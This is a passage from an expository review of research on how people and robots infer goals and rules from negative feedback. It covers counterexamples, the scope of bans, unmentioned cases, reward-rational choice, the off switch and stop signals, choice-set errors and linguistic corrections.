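| Any counterexample at random (strong sampling) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 |
| A counterexample that helps the learner (helpful sampling) | 1/4 | 1/16 | 4 |

The last row is a pragmatic reading because it depends on what the speaker left unsaid. If only classical music had the property, a helpful speaker would probably have mentioned Metallica.

Voorspoels and colleagues also simulated a world of 100 sounds, with more hypotheses, including "all sounds". Before hearing about the falling rock, the simulated learner gave Nirvana a probability of about 50%. Afterwards, this fell to 43% under weak sampling, but rose to 58% under strong sampling and 70% under helpful sampling. It fell under weak sampling because the falling rock had refuted "all sounds", one of the hypotheses that included Nirvana. The rise under helpful sampling is about as large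 as the rise in the students' ratings. However, the researchers chose the prior probabilities and category sizes, so the order of the three figures matters more than the close match.

### Helpful teachers and face-down cards

If the sampling assumption causes the effect, changing the assumption should remove it. In their third experiment, Voorspoels and colleagues gave 200 American adults similar facts with one of two stories about where the counterexample came from. One group heard that people in an earlier experiment had judged the counterexample helpful. The other group picked one of 49 face-down cards on the screen, each supposedly carrying a random fact, though every card would have given them the same one.

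People who believed the source was helpful became 0.41 standard deviations more willing to extend the property to things like Nirvana. Among those who drew a card, the change was 0.07 standard deviations, and the data favored no effect by about 7 to 1. The two groups also saw different practice and filler questions, with extra facts that were relevant for the first group and looked arbitrary for the second. Voorspoels and colleagues needed these questions to make the stories believable, so the experiment can't show how large the stories' effect would have been alone. But the stories and the questions both changed what people believed about how the facts were selected, and the critical facts were the same for both groups.

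Children make a similar distinction by the age of three. Lawson, Sipone and Harris (2023), in *Accentuate the negative*, showed 98 children aged three to five pictures of animals and told them, for example, that hawks have "omat bones" and donkeys don't. They then asked whether seagulls have omat bones. They told some children that the experimenter had grabbed the pictures from a box without looking, and others that the experimenter had picked them to teach the children about animals. When there was a counterexample like the donkey, children extended the property 70% of the time if told the pictures were picked for teaching and 52% if told they were grabbed. When children heard that donkeys had omat bones too, how the pictures were chosen made no reliable difference. Three- and four-year-olds needed to hear the word "not" to make the distinction. Saying that donkeys have some other kind of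 bones had the same effect consistently only among five-year-olds.

What people infer from a counterexample also depends on whether they chose it themselves. Voorspoels and colleagues describe a game, studied by Shafto and Goodman, in which people guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle on a grid. When a teacher marks points outside the rectangle, people assume those points lie just beyond its edges. They don't assume this about points they choose themselves, and they remain less certain.

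Much negative feedback resembles the version without a teacher, because the learner's own action determines which case gets feedback. The person objected to the mug in response to what the assistant did, and did not select it as the most instructive example of what to keep out of the dishwasher. An assistant that assumes the person chose the mug to show where the boundary lies, and concludes that all the other dishes can go in, has made the wrong sampling assumption. But when someone writes a list of forbidden items for a new assistant, they choose what to include, so the assistant can reasonably learn more from which items are listed.

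### Guessing whom a rule covers

The formula for strong sampling also applies to the scope of a ban. A hypothesis excludes *n* − |*h*| things, so a learner who assumes strong sampling prefers the smallest excluded class that fits the examples. Psychologists call this preference the size principle. It becomes stronger with each example because the probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of its examples.

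Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied how people work out who has to follow a rule. They note that parents seldom spell out moral rules to young children, and that their explicit instruction is typically "no!" or "don't!" The child has to infer a rule's scope from such cases.

In their experiment with 480 adults, two made-up groups, Hibbles and Glerks, lived together on an island with about 100 inhabitants. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video that singled out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each one "This is against the rule". They then judged whether other individuals, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group and a visitor to the island, were breaking the rule. The researchers varied the size of the four offenders' group.

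If Glerks make up 20% of the island, seven Glerks and 28 Hibbles wear ribbons. Seven islanders then break a rule that applies only to Glerks, and 35 break a rule that applies to everyone. Each Glerk in the video is therefore five times as likely under the narrow rule, and seeing four Glerks favors that rule by 5⁴, or 625, to 1. If Glerks make up 80% of the island, 28 islanders break the narrow rule and 35 break the broad one, so seeing four Glerks favors the narrow rule by only about 2.4 to 1.

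People's judgements moved in the predicted direction. They limited the rule to the group in the video on 54% of trials when that group made up 20% of the island's population, 45% when it made up half, and 43% when it made up 80%. The figure fell to 19% when everybody on the island belonged to the group. That last drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because an island with only one group gives people little reason to think of a rule for one group. On the islands with two groups, the figure fell by 11 percentage points in total.

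An unbiased learner facing odds of 625 to 1 would almost always choose the narrow rule. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may have a bias toward rules that apply to everyone. Alternatively, some participants may not have thought the video showed a random sample of offenders. If they assumed that somebody had looked only at Glerks and then checked for ribbons, seeing four Glerks would give them no evidence about whether Hibbles could wear ribbons.

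Partington and colleagues then tested 120 children aged five to eight. The seven- and eight-year-olds adjusted the rule's scope to the group's share of the population, as adults did. The five- and six-year-olds applied the rule widely regardless of the proportions, so a young child may take "don't" to cover more people than the evidence supports.

### Cases that no rule mentions

A learner who knows exactly what the rules cover may still meet a case that none of them mentions, and then needs a default, called a closure principle. The legal scholar John Mikhail describes two. Under natural liberty, anything that no rule forbids is permissible. Under residual prohibition, anything that no rule permits is forbidden. A robot that treats whatever experts avoid as forbidden applies something close to residual prohibition to their behaviour.

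In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) predicted that people would infer whether unmentioned actions are allowed from the rules a teacher chose to mention. People taught prohibitions should assume that everything else is allowed, since a teacher who lists what is forbidden presumably regards the rest as fine, and people taught permissions should assume the opposite. Several experiments with made-up rules for mice confirmed both predictions.

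Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the test with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, where the mice have a rule book that "has only two rules". Half the participants read that mice must not visit the red or yellow barn, and the other half read that mice may visit them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn. The average was 5.74 after the two prohibitions and 1.93 after the two permissions.

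People thought Marky could go into the green barn, even though it differs from the forbidden barns only in color. Similarity would suggest that he should stay out. But if mice had to stay out of every barn, the teacher could have said so in a single rule.

Logic doesn't explain the answers either. A book with only two permissions doesn't ban visits to the green barn, but people still thought that such visits broke the rules. They may have wondered why anyone would write down permission to visit two barns if mice could go anywhere. Some participants in earlier experiments gave similar explanations. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, quote one who reasoned that if the green barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that".

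The two defaults aren't equally strong. In two of that earlier paper's experiments, only people who had learned prohibitions gave answers that differed reliably from chance. Nichols and Gaus also found that people who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to infer liberty. The tendency weakened when the unmentioned action could cause harm.

However, an action can be permitted without being anyone's goal. Stegall and colleagues also asked how obligatory it was for Marky to visit the green barn. The average was 2.36 after two prohibitions and 1.34 after two permissions, both well below the middle of the scale. People could infer from the prohibitions where mice may go, but they had little reason to think that anyone wanted a mouse in the green barn.

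Another 40 adults instead learned that mice must visit both the red barn and the yellow barn. On a six-point scale, they rated the green barn 4.02 for being permissible and 2.68 for being forbidden. Stegall and colleagues take this as evidence that adults infer liberty from obligations too. But 4.02 was not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5, and the ratings varied almost as much as the scale allows. Many adults must have chosen numbers near one end or the other, so the result shows disagreement more than a shared leaning toward liberty.

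Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged four to six, replacing "permissible" with "okay" and "must" with "have to". After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 children said Marky could go into the green barn, and older children were more likely to say so. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said he couldn't, which narrowly missed significance. After two obligations, 23 of 33 said he couldn't, so the children leaned toward residual prohibition, whereas the adults had leaned slightly the other way. Young children often confuse what people should do with what they can do, and they may hear "you have to go into the red barn" as "go there and nowhere else". Stegall and colleagues don't mention telling the children that the farm had only two rules, so the children also had less reason than the adults to think the list was complete.

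### When silence means permission

If a teacher knows all the rules and would have mentioned any other ban, learners are justified in inferring that whatever wasn't banned is allowed. Adults in the mouse experiment had good reason to assume both conditions held, because they learned from the story how many rules there were, but either assumption can be false outside the laboratory.

Let *p* be the probability that an action is forbidden before the learner hears any rules, and *m* the chance that the teacher would mention the ban if there were one. If the action is permissible, the teacher is certain not to mention a ban. If it is forbidden, the teacher is silent with probability 1 − *m*. By Bayes' rule:

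P(forbidden | silence) = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)]

If the prior probability of a ban, *p*, is 50% and the teacher would mention nine bans in ten, silence lowers the probability to about 9%. If the teacher states every rule they know but knows only half of them, silence lowers it to about 33%. If *m*, the probability that the teacher would mention a ban, is zero, silence gives no information and the probability stays at 50%.

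Someone who calls out "Don't put that mug in the dishwasher" is close to the last case. They are reacting to one mug, not trying to list everything that might go wrong in the kitchen. The assistant can infer very little from their silence about the crystal glasses, so it should fall back on what it already believes about crystal.

The formula also suggests why the inference is weaker for actions that could hurt someone, because these have a higher *p*. If *p* is 90%, an action the teacher hasn't mentioned has a 47% chance of being forbidden, even if the teacher mentions nine bans in ten. Harm can also lower *m*, because a teacher may see no need to forbid something that everybody knows is wrong, such as setting fire to the curtains.

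Gaus and Nichols describe a case from cricket where the inference failed despite the game's detailed written rules. In a one-day match in February 1981, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. The batsman could get them only by hitting the ball over the boundary without a bounce. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball underarm along the ground, which made such a hit impossible. Officials held that the rules permitted this. By natural liberty, their ruling should have settled the matter, but the affair caused a furor that drew in the Australian prime minister and badly blemished Chappell's career. The players had an unwritten rule against what he did, so the lack of a written ban was no evidence that they would accept it.

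Gaus and Nichols nevertheless argue that a society does better with natural liberty, because people can then try new things as circumstances change without asking permission. Their argument has to rest on the benefits of experiment, because silence is least informative about new things. A teacher can't mention a ban on something nobody has thought of, so *m* is close to zero for a new action, and the absence of a rule gives the learner no reason to think that people would approve.

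## Reading "Do not go into the water" as a choice among messages

Jeon and colleagues argue that a robot told "Do not go into the water" shouldn't just stand still, even though that would obey the instruction, because a person who wanted it to do nothing would have said so. Adults reasoned similarly about the mice and the barns when they drew conclusions from a rule that the teacher hadn't written. Jeon and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula that also covers shoves, scoldings and the off switch.

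### Options, groundings and a noisy chooser

The reward-rational choice approach treats feedback as a choice from everything the person could have said or done, called the choice set. This set is explicit when, for example, a person compares two video clips, since the clips are the only options. With a spoken instruction it is implicit, and the robot has to guess what else the speaker might have said.

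A reward function scores behaviour, so it can't score a sentence directly. The robot needs a grounding function, which maps each option in the choice set to the behaviour it stands for. A clip stands for the behaviour it shows, but a sentence usually fits many behaviours, and the simplest grounding gives them equal probability.

The chance that a person with reward function *r* picks option *c* from choice set *C* is then:

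P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β · *V*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β · *V*(*c*′))

*V*(*c*) = the average of *r*(ξ) over behaviours ξ drawn from ψ(*c*)

Here ξ is a course of behaviour, *r*(ξ) is its reward and ψ is the grounding function. *V*(*c*) is the average reward if the robot took *c* literally. The sum in the denominator runs over every option *c*′ in the choice set. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the best one. Each extra point of average reward multiplies an option's odds relative to any other option by *e*^β, which is about 7.4 when β is 2.

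Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential by imagining a person who settles for good enough, so their choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. Many patterns of choice would produce the same average shortfall. The formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which adds no other assumptions about the person. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

After hearing the feedback, the robot uses these chances in Bayes' rule to update its belief about the person's reward function.

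### Crossing or standing still

Suppose a robot at the edge of a pond can stay where it is, take a path around the pond or go through the water. If the person wants it on the other side, staying is worth 0 and the path 1. If they want it to keep still, staying is worth 1 and the path 0. Going through the water is worth −1 in both cases. The robot assigns the two goals equal probability. The person can say "not the water", "stay" or "cross", and β is 2.

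| Message | What it allows | Average value if the person wants a crossing | Average value if they want stillness | Chance of the message if they want a crossing | Chance if they want stillness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not the water" | stay, path | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| "stay" | stay | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| "cross" | path, water | 0 | −0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

When the robot hears "not the water", the probability that the person wants a crossing rises from 0.5 to 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.26), or about 0.69. The expected value is then 0.69 for taking the path and 0.31 for standing still, so the robot takes the path.

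"Not the water" has an average value of 0.5 under both goals, so the message doesn't favor either goal by itself. The evidence comes from the other two messages. If the person had wanted stillness, "stay" would have been a much better choice, and they didn't use it.

If the robot believes that "stay" was never an option, it expects someone who wants a crossing to say "not the water" with probability 0.73 and someone who wants stillness to say it with probability 0.88, because the only alternative is "cross". The probability of the crossing goal falls to about 0.45, and the robot stands still. The sentence, its literal meaning and the two goals are the same as before, so the difference comes from the robot's belief about what else the person could have said.

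Adding a message can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the person could have said "take the path" as well as the original three messages. Someone who wants a crossing would then have had a better message too, and the probability of the crossing goal drops to about 0.49. So the argument that the person "would have said so" works only if the robot assumes that "stay" came to mind more easily than "take the path". That may well be true, for instance if the person can't see the path from where they are standing, but the robot's designer has to add this assumption because it isn't part of the formula.

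A choice set therefore differs from a contrast set, which contains what a listener thinks might replace the excluded thing. Here the path is in the contrast set whether or not anyone could have said "take the path".

The conclusion also depends on β. With the original three messages, the crossing goal has a probability of 0.58 if β is 1 and 0.92 if β is 5, because not saying "stay" is stronger evidence when the speaker is more reliable. The formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so a robot can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about people who demonstrate a task. A learner that misjudges how random their actions are infers the right reward multiplied by a constant.

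### The rational speech acts model

Jeon and colleagues describe their account of language as equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard model of pragmatic reasoning. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) summarises that model as Bayesian inference about how a partner produces messages, built on literal word meanings. The model starts with an imaginary listener who takes every message literally. A speaker chooses messages with this listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener infers what the speaker meant from the message. In the pond example, the grounding function corresponds to the literal listener, the choice formula to the speaker, and Bayes' rule to the pragmatic listener.

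How close the match is depends on what the speaker is trying to achieve. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), a paper on database queries in everyday language, gives the speaker's side of the usual model as:

P(*u* | *m*) ∝ exp(α · *U*(*u*, *m*) − *cost*(*u*))

The speaker wants to convey meaning *m* and considers message *u*. *U* measures how well the message distinguishes *m* from other meanings, and is usually the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener assigns to *m*. *Cost* is the effort of producing the message, and α plays the role of β. This speaker wants the listener to understand, whereas the speaker in reward-rational choice wants the robot to behave well and can produce any message without effort.

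The two versions often give similar results, but they differ when the stakes change. If the intended meaning is either "path" or "stay", α is 2 and message costs are zero, the usual model gives the path a probability of 0.71 after "not the water", or 0.33 if the message "stay" isn't available. If the reward for going into the water is −10 instead of −1, the usual model still gives 0.71, because the messages distinguish the meanings just as well as before. The reward version rises from 0.69 to 0.73, because saying "cross" to a literal robot has become dangerous.

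The equivalence claim therefore holds for a version of the model in which the speaker cares about the reward from the listener's behaviour. The model is typically intended for language only, so *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (2025) extended it to include the rewards of actions and the effort they take, such as how far each partner would have to walk.

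A penalty for effort would also be a useful addition to reward-rational choice. If the effort of thinking of "take the path" subtracts 2 from its exponent, the probability of the crossing goal recovers from 0.49 to 0.65. The robot then has to estimate how hard each message was to think of, instead of deciding whether each one was possible or impossible.

### Punishment and the off switch

Punishment seems to need no interpretation, since a robot could simply record a scolding as −1 and praise as +1. But Jeon and colleagues cite studies showing that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. In their formula, praise therefore stands for what the robot did, and punishment stands for what the person expected it to do:

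P(punish | *r*) = exp(β · *r*(expected)) / [exp(β · *r*(expected)) + exp(β · *r*(actual))]

Preference learning uses the same formula to compare two outputs, except that here the person only imagines one of them. Suppose β is 1 and the household assistant leaves the mug to soak, which is worth 5 to the owner. If the owner expected it to wash the mug straight away, worth 8, they will scold it with probability 0.95. If they expected it to throw the mug in the bin, worth −10, they will almost certainly praise it for the same behaviour.

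A scolding means that the robot did worse than the person expected. It would be very informative if the robot knew what the person had expected, because the robot would then know of a better behaviour. Usually the robot has to guess, and if it guesses that the person expected something awful, it will wrongly conclude that its own behaviour was even worse.

Switching the robot off is also a comparison, because the person could either press the switch or do nothing. Jeon and colleagues ground "off" in what the robot has done so far, followed by staying where it is for the rest of the time. They ground doing nothing in whatever the robot was about to do. Pressing the switch therefore shows that freezing is better than carrying on. If the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil, freezing is a poor outcome, so the person must think the robot was about to do something very bad. But pressing the switch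 gives no information about putting the pan down safely, because that wasn't one of the two options.

The timing matters too. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, developed a method for learning one reward function from several kinds of feedback, including stop signals. Their model adds up how far each of the robot's actions has fallen short of the best one, and the chance of a stop grows with the total:

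P(stop now) = 1 − exp(−λ · total shortfall so far)

Here λ measures how unforgiving the person is, and the full model can also give less weight to older mistakes. If λ is 0.1 and the robot loses one point per step, the person has about a 10% chance of stopping it at the first step and, if it is still going, a 39% chance at the fifth.

Baur and colleagues tested the method on simulated feedback in small grid worlds and standard control tasks. Stop signals clearly marked the bad regions but gave little guidance beyond avoiding them. Adding them to other feedback often helped. In one grid world, adding stop signals to demonstrations raised performance from 95 to 100, and adding them to ratings raised it from 59 to 71, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is near-optimal. Some of the gain may come from having more data, because each kind of feedback added its own examples. When the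 researchers held the total amount of data fixed, a single informative kind of feedback often worked better than a mixture in the grid worlds.

If pressing the switch is a choice, so is leaving it alone, and the robot should treat being left alone as some evidence of approval, provided the person is paying attention. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) questions the assumptions behind this inference. Earlier methods assume that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake, and that they can accurately predict when it will. These methods don't account for how the robot's movement may change how readily people step in.

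A person who can give feedback in several ways also chooses which to use. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid with lava, whose supervisor could either correct its route or switch it off. When every available correction went through lava, the supervisor tended to switch the robot off. A robot that took this choice into account became more certain that lava was bad than one that considered only the fact that it had been switched off. But when the supervisor picked the type of feedback at random and the robot assumed the choice was deliberate, the robot's beliefs became badly wrong. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption for people who are poor at choosing the right kind of feedback.

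### When the robot has the wrong options in mind

The pond example showed that one missing message can reverse a conclusion. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studied such errors systematically. In its opening example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

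A robot can sometimes detect this kind of error. If the person does something that the robot's model of their options rules out, the model must be wrong, and the robot can fall back on some safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues studied the cases where the robot can't detect the error. They sorted these by whether the robot's choice set leaves out real options, includes false ones or does both, and by whether the person was able to pick the best option in either set.

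They then simulated people demonstrating routes through four grid worlds containing lava and a goal square, and ran each type of error 24 times. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot gets than one that knows the person's real options. Regret is negative when the mistake helps.

| Class | The robot's choice set | Could the person pick the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
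| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Includes false options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Includes false options | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. The average regrets for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. The theorem assumes that any combination of choice sets is as likely as the same combination with the person's and the robot's sets swapped, and that the person gives the same feedback from either set. The expected regret is then exactly zero, because for every case in which the error hurts, the swapped case is equally likely and the error helps by the same amount.

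The pond example can illustrate this, although the simulations used only demonstrations. A person who wants the robot to cross and always picks the best message says "not the water" whether or not "stay" is available. If "stay" is available but the robot doesn't know this, it stands still when it should have taken the path, and loses a point. If "stay" isn't available but the robot thinks it is, it takes the path and gains a point, whereas a correctly informed robot would have stood still.

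The second condition fails for a person who wants the robot to stay still. They say "stay" if they can, and "not the water" only if they can't. If the robot wrongly thinks "stay" was available when it hears "not the water", it takes the path and loses a point. If it wrongly thinks "stay" was unavailable and the person says "stay", it can tell that something is wrong. This second mistake brings no gain to offset the loss from the first.

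Under the theorem, errors in opposite directions cancel out on average, but this doesn't help a designer whose errors all go in the same direction. A designer who routinely forgets options will get the losses of A1 without the gains of A2.

Freedman and colleagues built a fifth grid world around a more realistic error. People often use "goal" to mean the end of a journey, so their simulated person considered only routes that finished at the goal square. The robot treated the goal as just one feature of the map and also considered routes that finished elsewhere. One of these avoided the lava altogether, but the person never considered it and demonstrated a long route through lava to the goal. The robot inferred that the person had rejected the lava-free route, and so it inferred the person's preferences very inaccurately, with a regret of 0.666.

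The worst results came from class B3, where regret reached 24.7 in one run. In the paper's example, the person can choose only between two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's choice set contains this route and several shorter ones that cross less lava, but not the other bad route. To the robot, the person seems to have picked the longest route with the most lava, so it concludes that they like lava and long journeys, although they dislike both.

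To avoid this, Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large choice set. The robot is then more likely to include something worse than what the person picked, so it won't mistake a less bad option for the person's favorite. But the fifth grid world and the pond both show that false options can also do harm. If "take the path" never occurred to the person and a cautious designer adds it to the robot's choice set, the probability of the crossing goal falls from 0.69 to 0.49 and the robot stands still. A large choice set protects against the worst errors, but it can also lead the robot to draw conclusions from the person not saying something they never thought of.

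### When the robot misjudges the person

Even with the right choice set, the robot may connect the feedback to the wrong behaviour. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, people watching a video sometimes approved because they thought the hand was grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attaching feedback to what the person believes happened. Here, the robot would learn that grasping is good, even though it hadn't grasped anything.

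The same idea applies to exclusions. If the owner shouts "no" because they think the assistant is taking the mug to the dishwasher, they are objecting to the dishwasher, even if the assistant is heading for the sink. Nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré work out when a model flexible enough to include the true one is sufficient. Their work is theoretical, and they leave practical tests to others.

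People also pay more attention to some things than others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single β with a separate one for each feature of a task, so a demonstration can be good evidence about spills but weak evidence about noise. People also change their minds as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models the person as still learning, and notes that earlier models assume a person's way of behaving stays fixed.

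No model of a person will be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model can make the inferred reward almost arbitrarily wrong. This can happen when the person's true behaviour differs slightly from the model at exactly the actions the robot observes, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model if, roughly, making something more rewarding never makes people turn away from it. However, they found simple navigation problems that break this condition.

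Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". The type of error also matters. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that irrational behaviour did much less harm to the robot's conclusions than the robot's mistaken assumption that the person was choosing according to the standard formula.

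Using several kinds of feedback offers some protection against a wrong model of how the person gives feedback. Baur and colleagues tested systems with a wrong model of how readily the person would press stop. In two grid worlds, a system that learned only from stops kept 35% and 22% of its performance, while one that also learned from comparisons, ratings and demonstrations kept 100% and 90%. But when the model of the demonstrations was wrong, the combined system kept only between 38% and 50%.

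Perhaps the riskiest assumption is that the person is trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a literal person, who just does the task, with a pedagogic person, who acts to inform a literal robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic. The best team is a pedagogic person with a pedagogic robot. But Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, so a robot that can't tell which kind of person it has is safer assuming a literal one.

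They also tested the robots on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of colored tiles, some of which lost them points. In half of the conditions, they asked people simply to score points, and in the other half they told people that a learner would watch. The literal robot inferred the rewards at least as accurately as the pedagogic robot whether or not people were trying to teach, even though the pedagogic model better predicted what the teachers would do. A model can predict behaviour well and still be poor for inferring goals, because inference depends on how behaviour differs between goals.

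Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left, with the person going first. The "side" shape needs both blocks at the side. The "mixed" shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A literal robot assumes that someone who wants the mixed shape is equally likely to start with either. If *b* is its prior for the side shape, then after the person puts a block at the side:

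P(side shape | block at the side) = *b* / [*b* + (1 − *b*)/2] = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

With a prior of 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the mixed shape. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot also completes the mixed shape, so the person has no move that will get them the side shape.

A pragmatic robot, Lazarski and Fisac's term for a pedagogic one, reasons as the robot did at the pond. Someone who wanted the mixed shape could have made that clear by starting with the top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the side shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the robot can identify the goal this way in one move if every goal has its own signal, the person loses nothing by sending it, and the person chooses almost perfectly. They tested the method only in simulation.

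Their example also shows what the robot risks if the person isn't signalling. Suppose one user in five wants the side shape. A literal robot always builds the mixed shape, so it is right 80% of the time whatever the users do. A pragmatic robot is always right with users who signal, but only 60% of the time with literal users, who start the mixed shape at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot therefore does better than the literal one only if more than half of users are signalling.

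The pedagogic model was the better fit for 70% of the people asked to teach in the tile experiment. That share would be enough to give the pedagogic robot an advantage in the block game, but the robot had none on the tiles. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of literal and pedagogic people explained only part of the robot's poor performance, so the teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

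## Learning a goal from spoken corrections

The teachers in the tile experiment could only move around a grid. People who can talk can also, for example, name the mistake, offer an alternative or give a reason. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, looked at what people say when nobody tells them how to teach. They paired 208 online participants. In each pair, the learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen and collect colored shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. A shape's color determined whether it gained or lost points, and its form determined how many. The teacher could see these values and send any messages they liked after each round.

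Teachers judged what the learner had just done ("Not a good move") in 63% of rounds. In 34% they described what was valuable ("I think Yellow is bad"), and in only 6% did they name a better action ("Top left would have been better"). They mostly began with descriptions and switched to praise and criticism as the learner improved.

The most common kind of feedback was therefore the most ambiguous. If the robot has collected three pink circles and two yellow squares, "Not a good move" doesn't show which of them was the mistake.

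### A literal learner and a pragmatic one

Sumers and colleagues built a literal learner that turns each message into a number for its sentiment, such as −16 for "I think Yellow is bad". It then works out which kinds of shape the message refers to and adjusts its estimates of their values to fit:

sentiment = **f** · **w** + noise

Here **w** lists the value of each kind of shape, and **f** gives each kind's share of what the message refers to. "Yellow" refers to the three yellow kinds equally, while "Not a good move" refers to whatever the robot collected.

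The pragmatic learner adds two rules. If a message mentions something without any sentiment, such as "pink circles", the learner treats it as praise. It also assumes that teachers mention what matters, so after each message it lowers its estimates for everything the message didn't refer to. Both rules are shortcuts that replace the rational speech acts model's full reasoning about a speaker's options. A third learner is a small neural network trained on the human games.

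With new human teachers, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the neural network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, with the advantage of seeing their score after each round. The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9), but this comparison tested both rules together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

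The second rule can mislead the learner when the feedback is an exclusion. "I think Yellow is bad" is a reason to prefer pink and blue, but the rule lowers the learner's ratings of those colors too. It uses a sentiment of −30, stronger than the −16 for the remark itself, so a learner with no earlier evidence could rate pink and blue below yellow. Similarly, after "Not a good move" the rule lowers the ratings of the kinds of shape that the robot left behind. The rule probably worked in this game because teachers rarely described what was bad. The neural network also had trouble with negative descriptions because it was trained on so few of them.

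### What the choice of words reveals

A speaker can care about a feature they don't mention. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is also the most expensive. They could have called it "the expensive flight", so they probably care about the airline. But they may still prefer to pay less, all else being equal.

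Lin and colleagues collected messages from a game in which one player had made-up preferences over eight features of a flight, such as airline, price and number of stops. This player described the best of three flights to a partner, who earned more by guessing correctly in later rounds without asking for another description. Some messages applied only to the current choice ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others, such as "anything but american", also applied to later ones.

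Their model assumes that a message *u* from someone with preferences *r* can serve either purpose:

P(*u* | *r*) = α · P(*u* picks out the best flight now | *r*) + (1 − α) · P(*u* describes *r*)

They set α to 0.5. The first part lets the model learn about features the message leaves out, because the chosen flight has a price and an arrival time even if the person mentioned only the airline. This part can infer little from "anything but american" if two other flights remain, but the second part can still infer a dislike of the airline.

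Lin and colleagues then tested how often the inferred preferences picked the right flight from new sets of three. The first part alone was right 52.8% of the time, the second part alone 57.8%, and the two together 59.1%. For comparison, knowing three of the eight preferences perfectly and nothing about the others would give 60.2% accuracy. The descriptions helped most in early rounds. Later, people tended to repeat their strongest preferences, while each new flight gave evidence about all eight features.

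### For now or for good

Whether a remark applies only to the current case may depend on how closely the speaker expects to supervise. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, model a guide who advises a mushroom picker and wants the picker to do well over the next *H* choices:

value of a message = (1/*H*) · reward now + (1 − 1/*H*) · average reward later

If the picker has only one choice to make, only the current patch of mushrooms matters. With four choices, later patches get three quarters of the weight. In simulations, instructions to pick a particular mushroom worked better when the picker had few choices to make, and descriptions of what makes mushrooms good or bad worked better when it had many. The 99 people in the experiment also preferred instructions for tourists who would visit one patch, and descriptions for tourists who would visit two or four.

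A listener can use this pattern to infer how widely a message should apply. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present case, so the listener should generalise cautiously, while a description suggests that the speaker wants the message to apply more widely. A listener that inferred *H* from the message earned an average of 0.94 points per later choice. A literal listener earned 0.79, listeners that each assumed a fixed *H* earned 0.83 and 0.91, and perfect choices would have earned 1.75.

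By this reasoning, "Don't put that mug in the dishwasher" may apply only to the mug, while "Dishwashers ruin painted china" should also apply to a painted bowl. But the experiment doesn't test instructions like the first one. Participants could describe a feature as bad, but they could only give instructions to pick a mushroom, not to leave one.

### Learning a rule and a color word together

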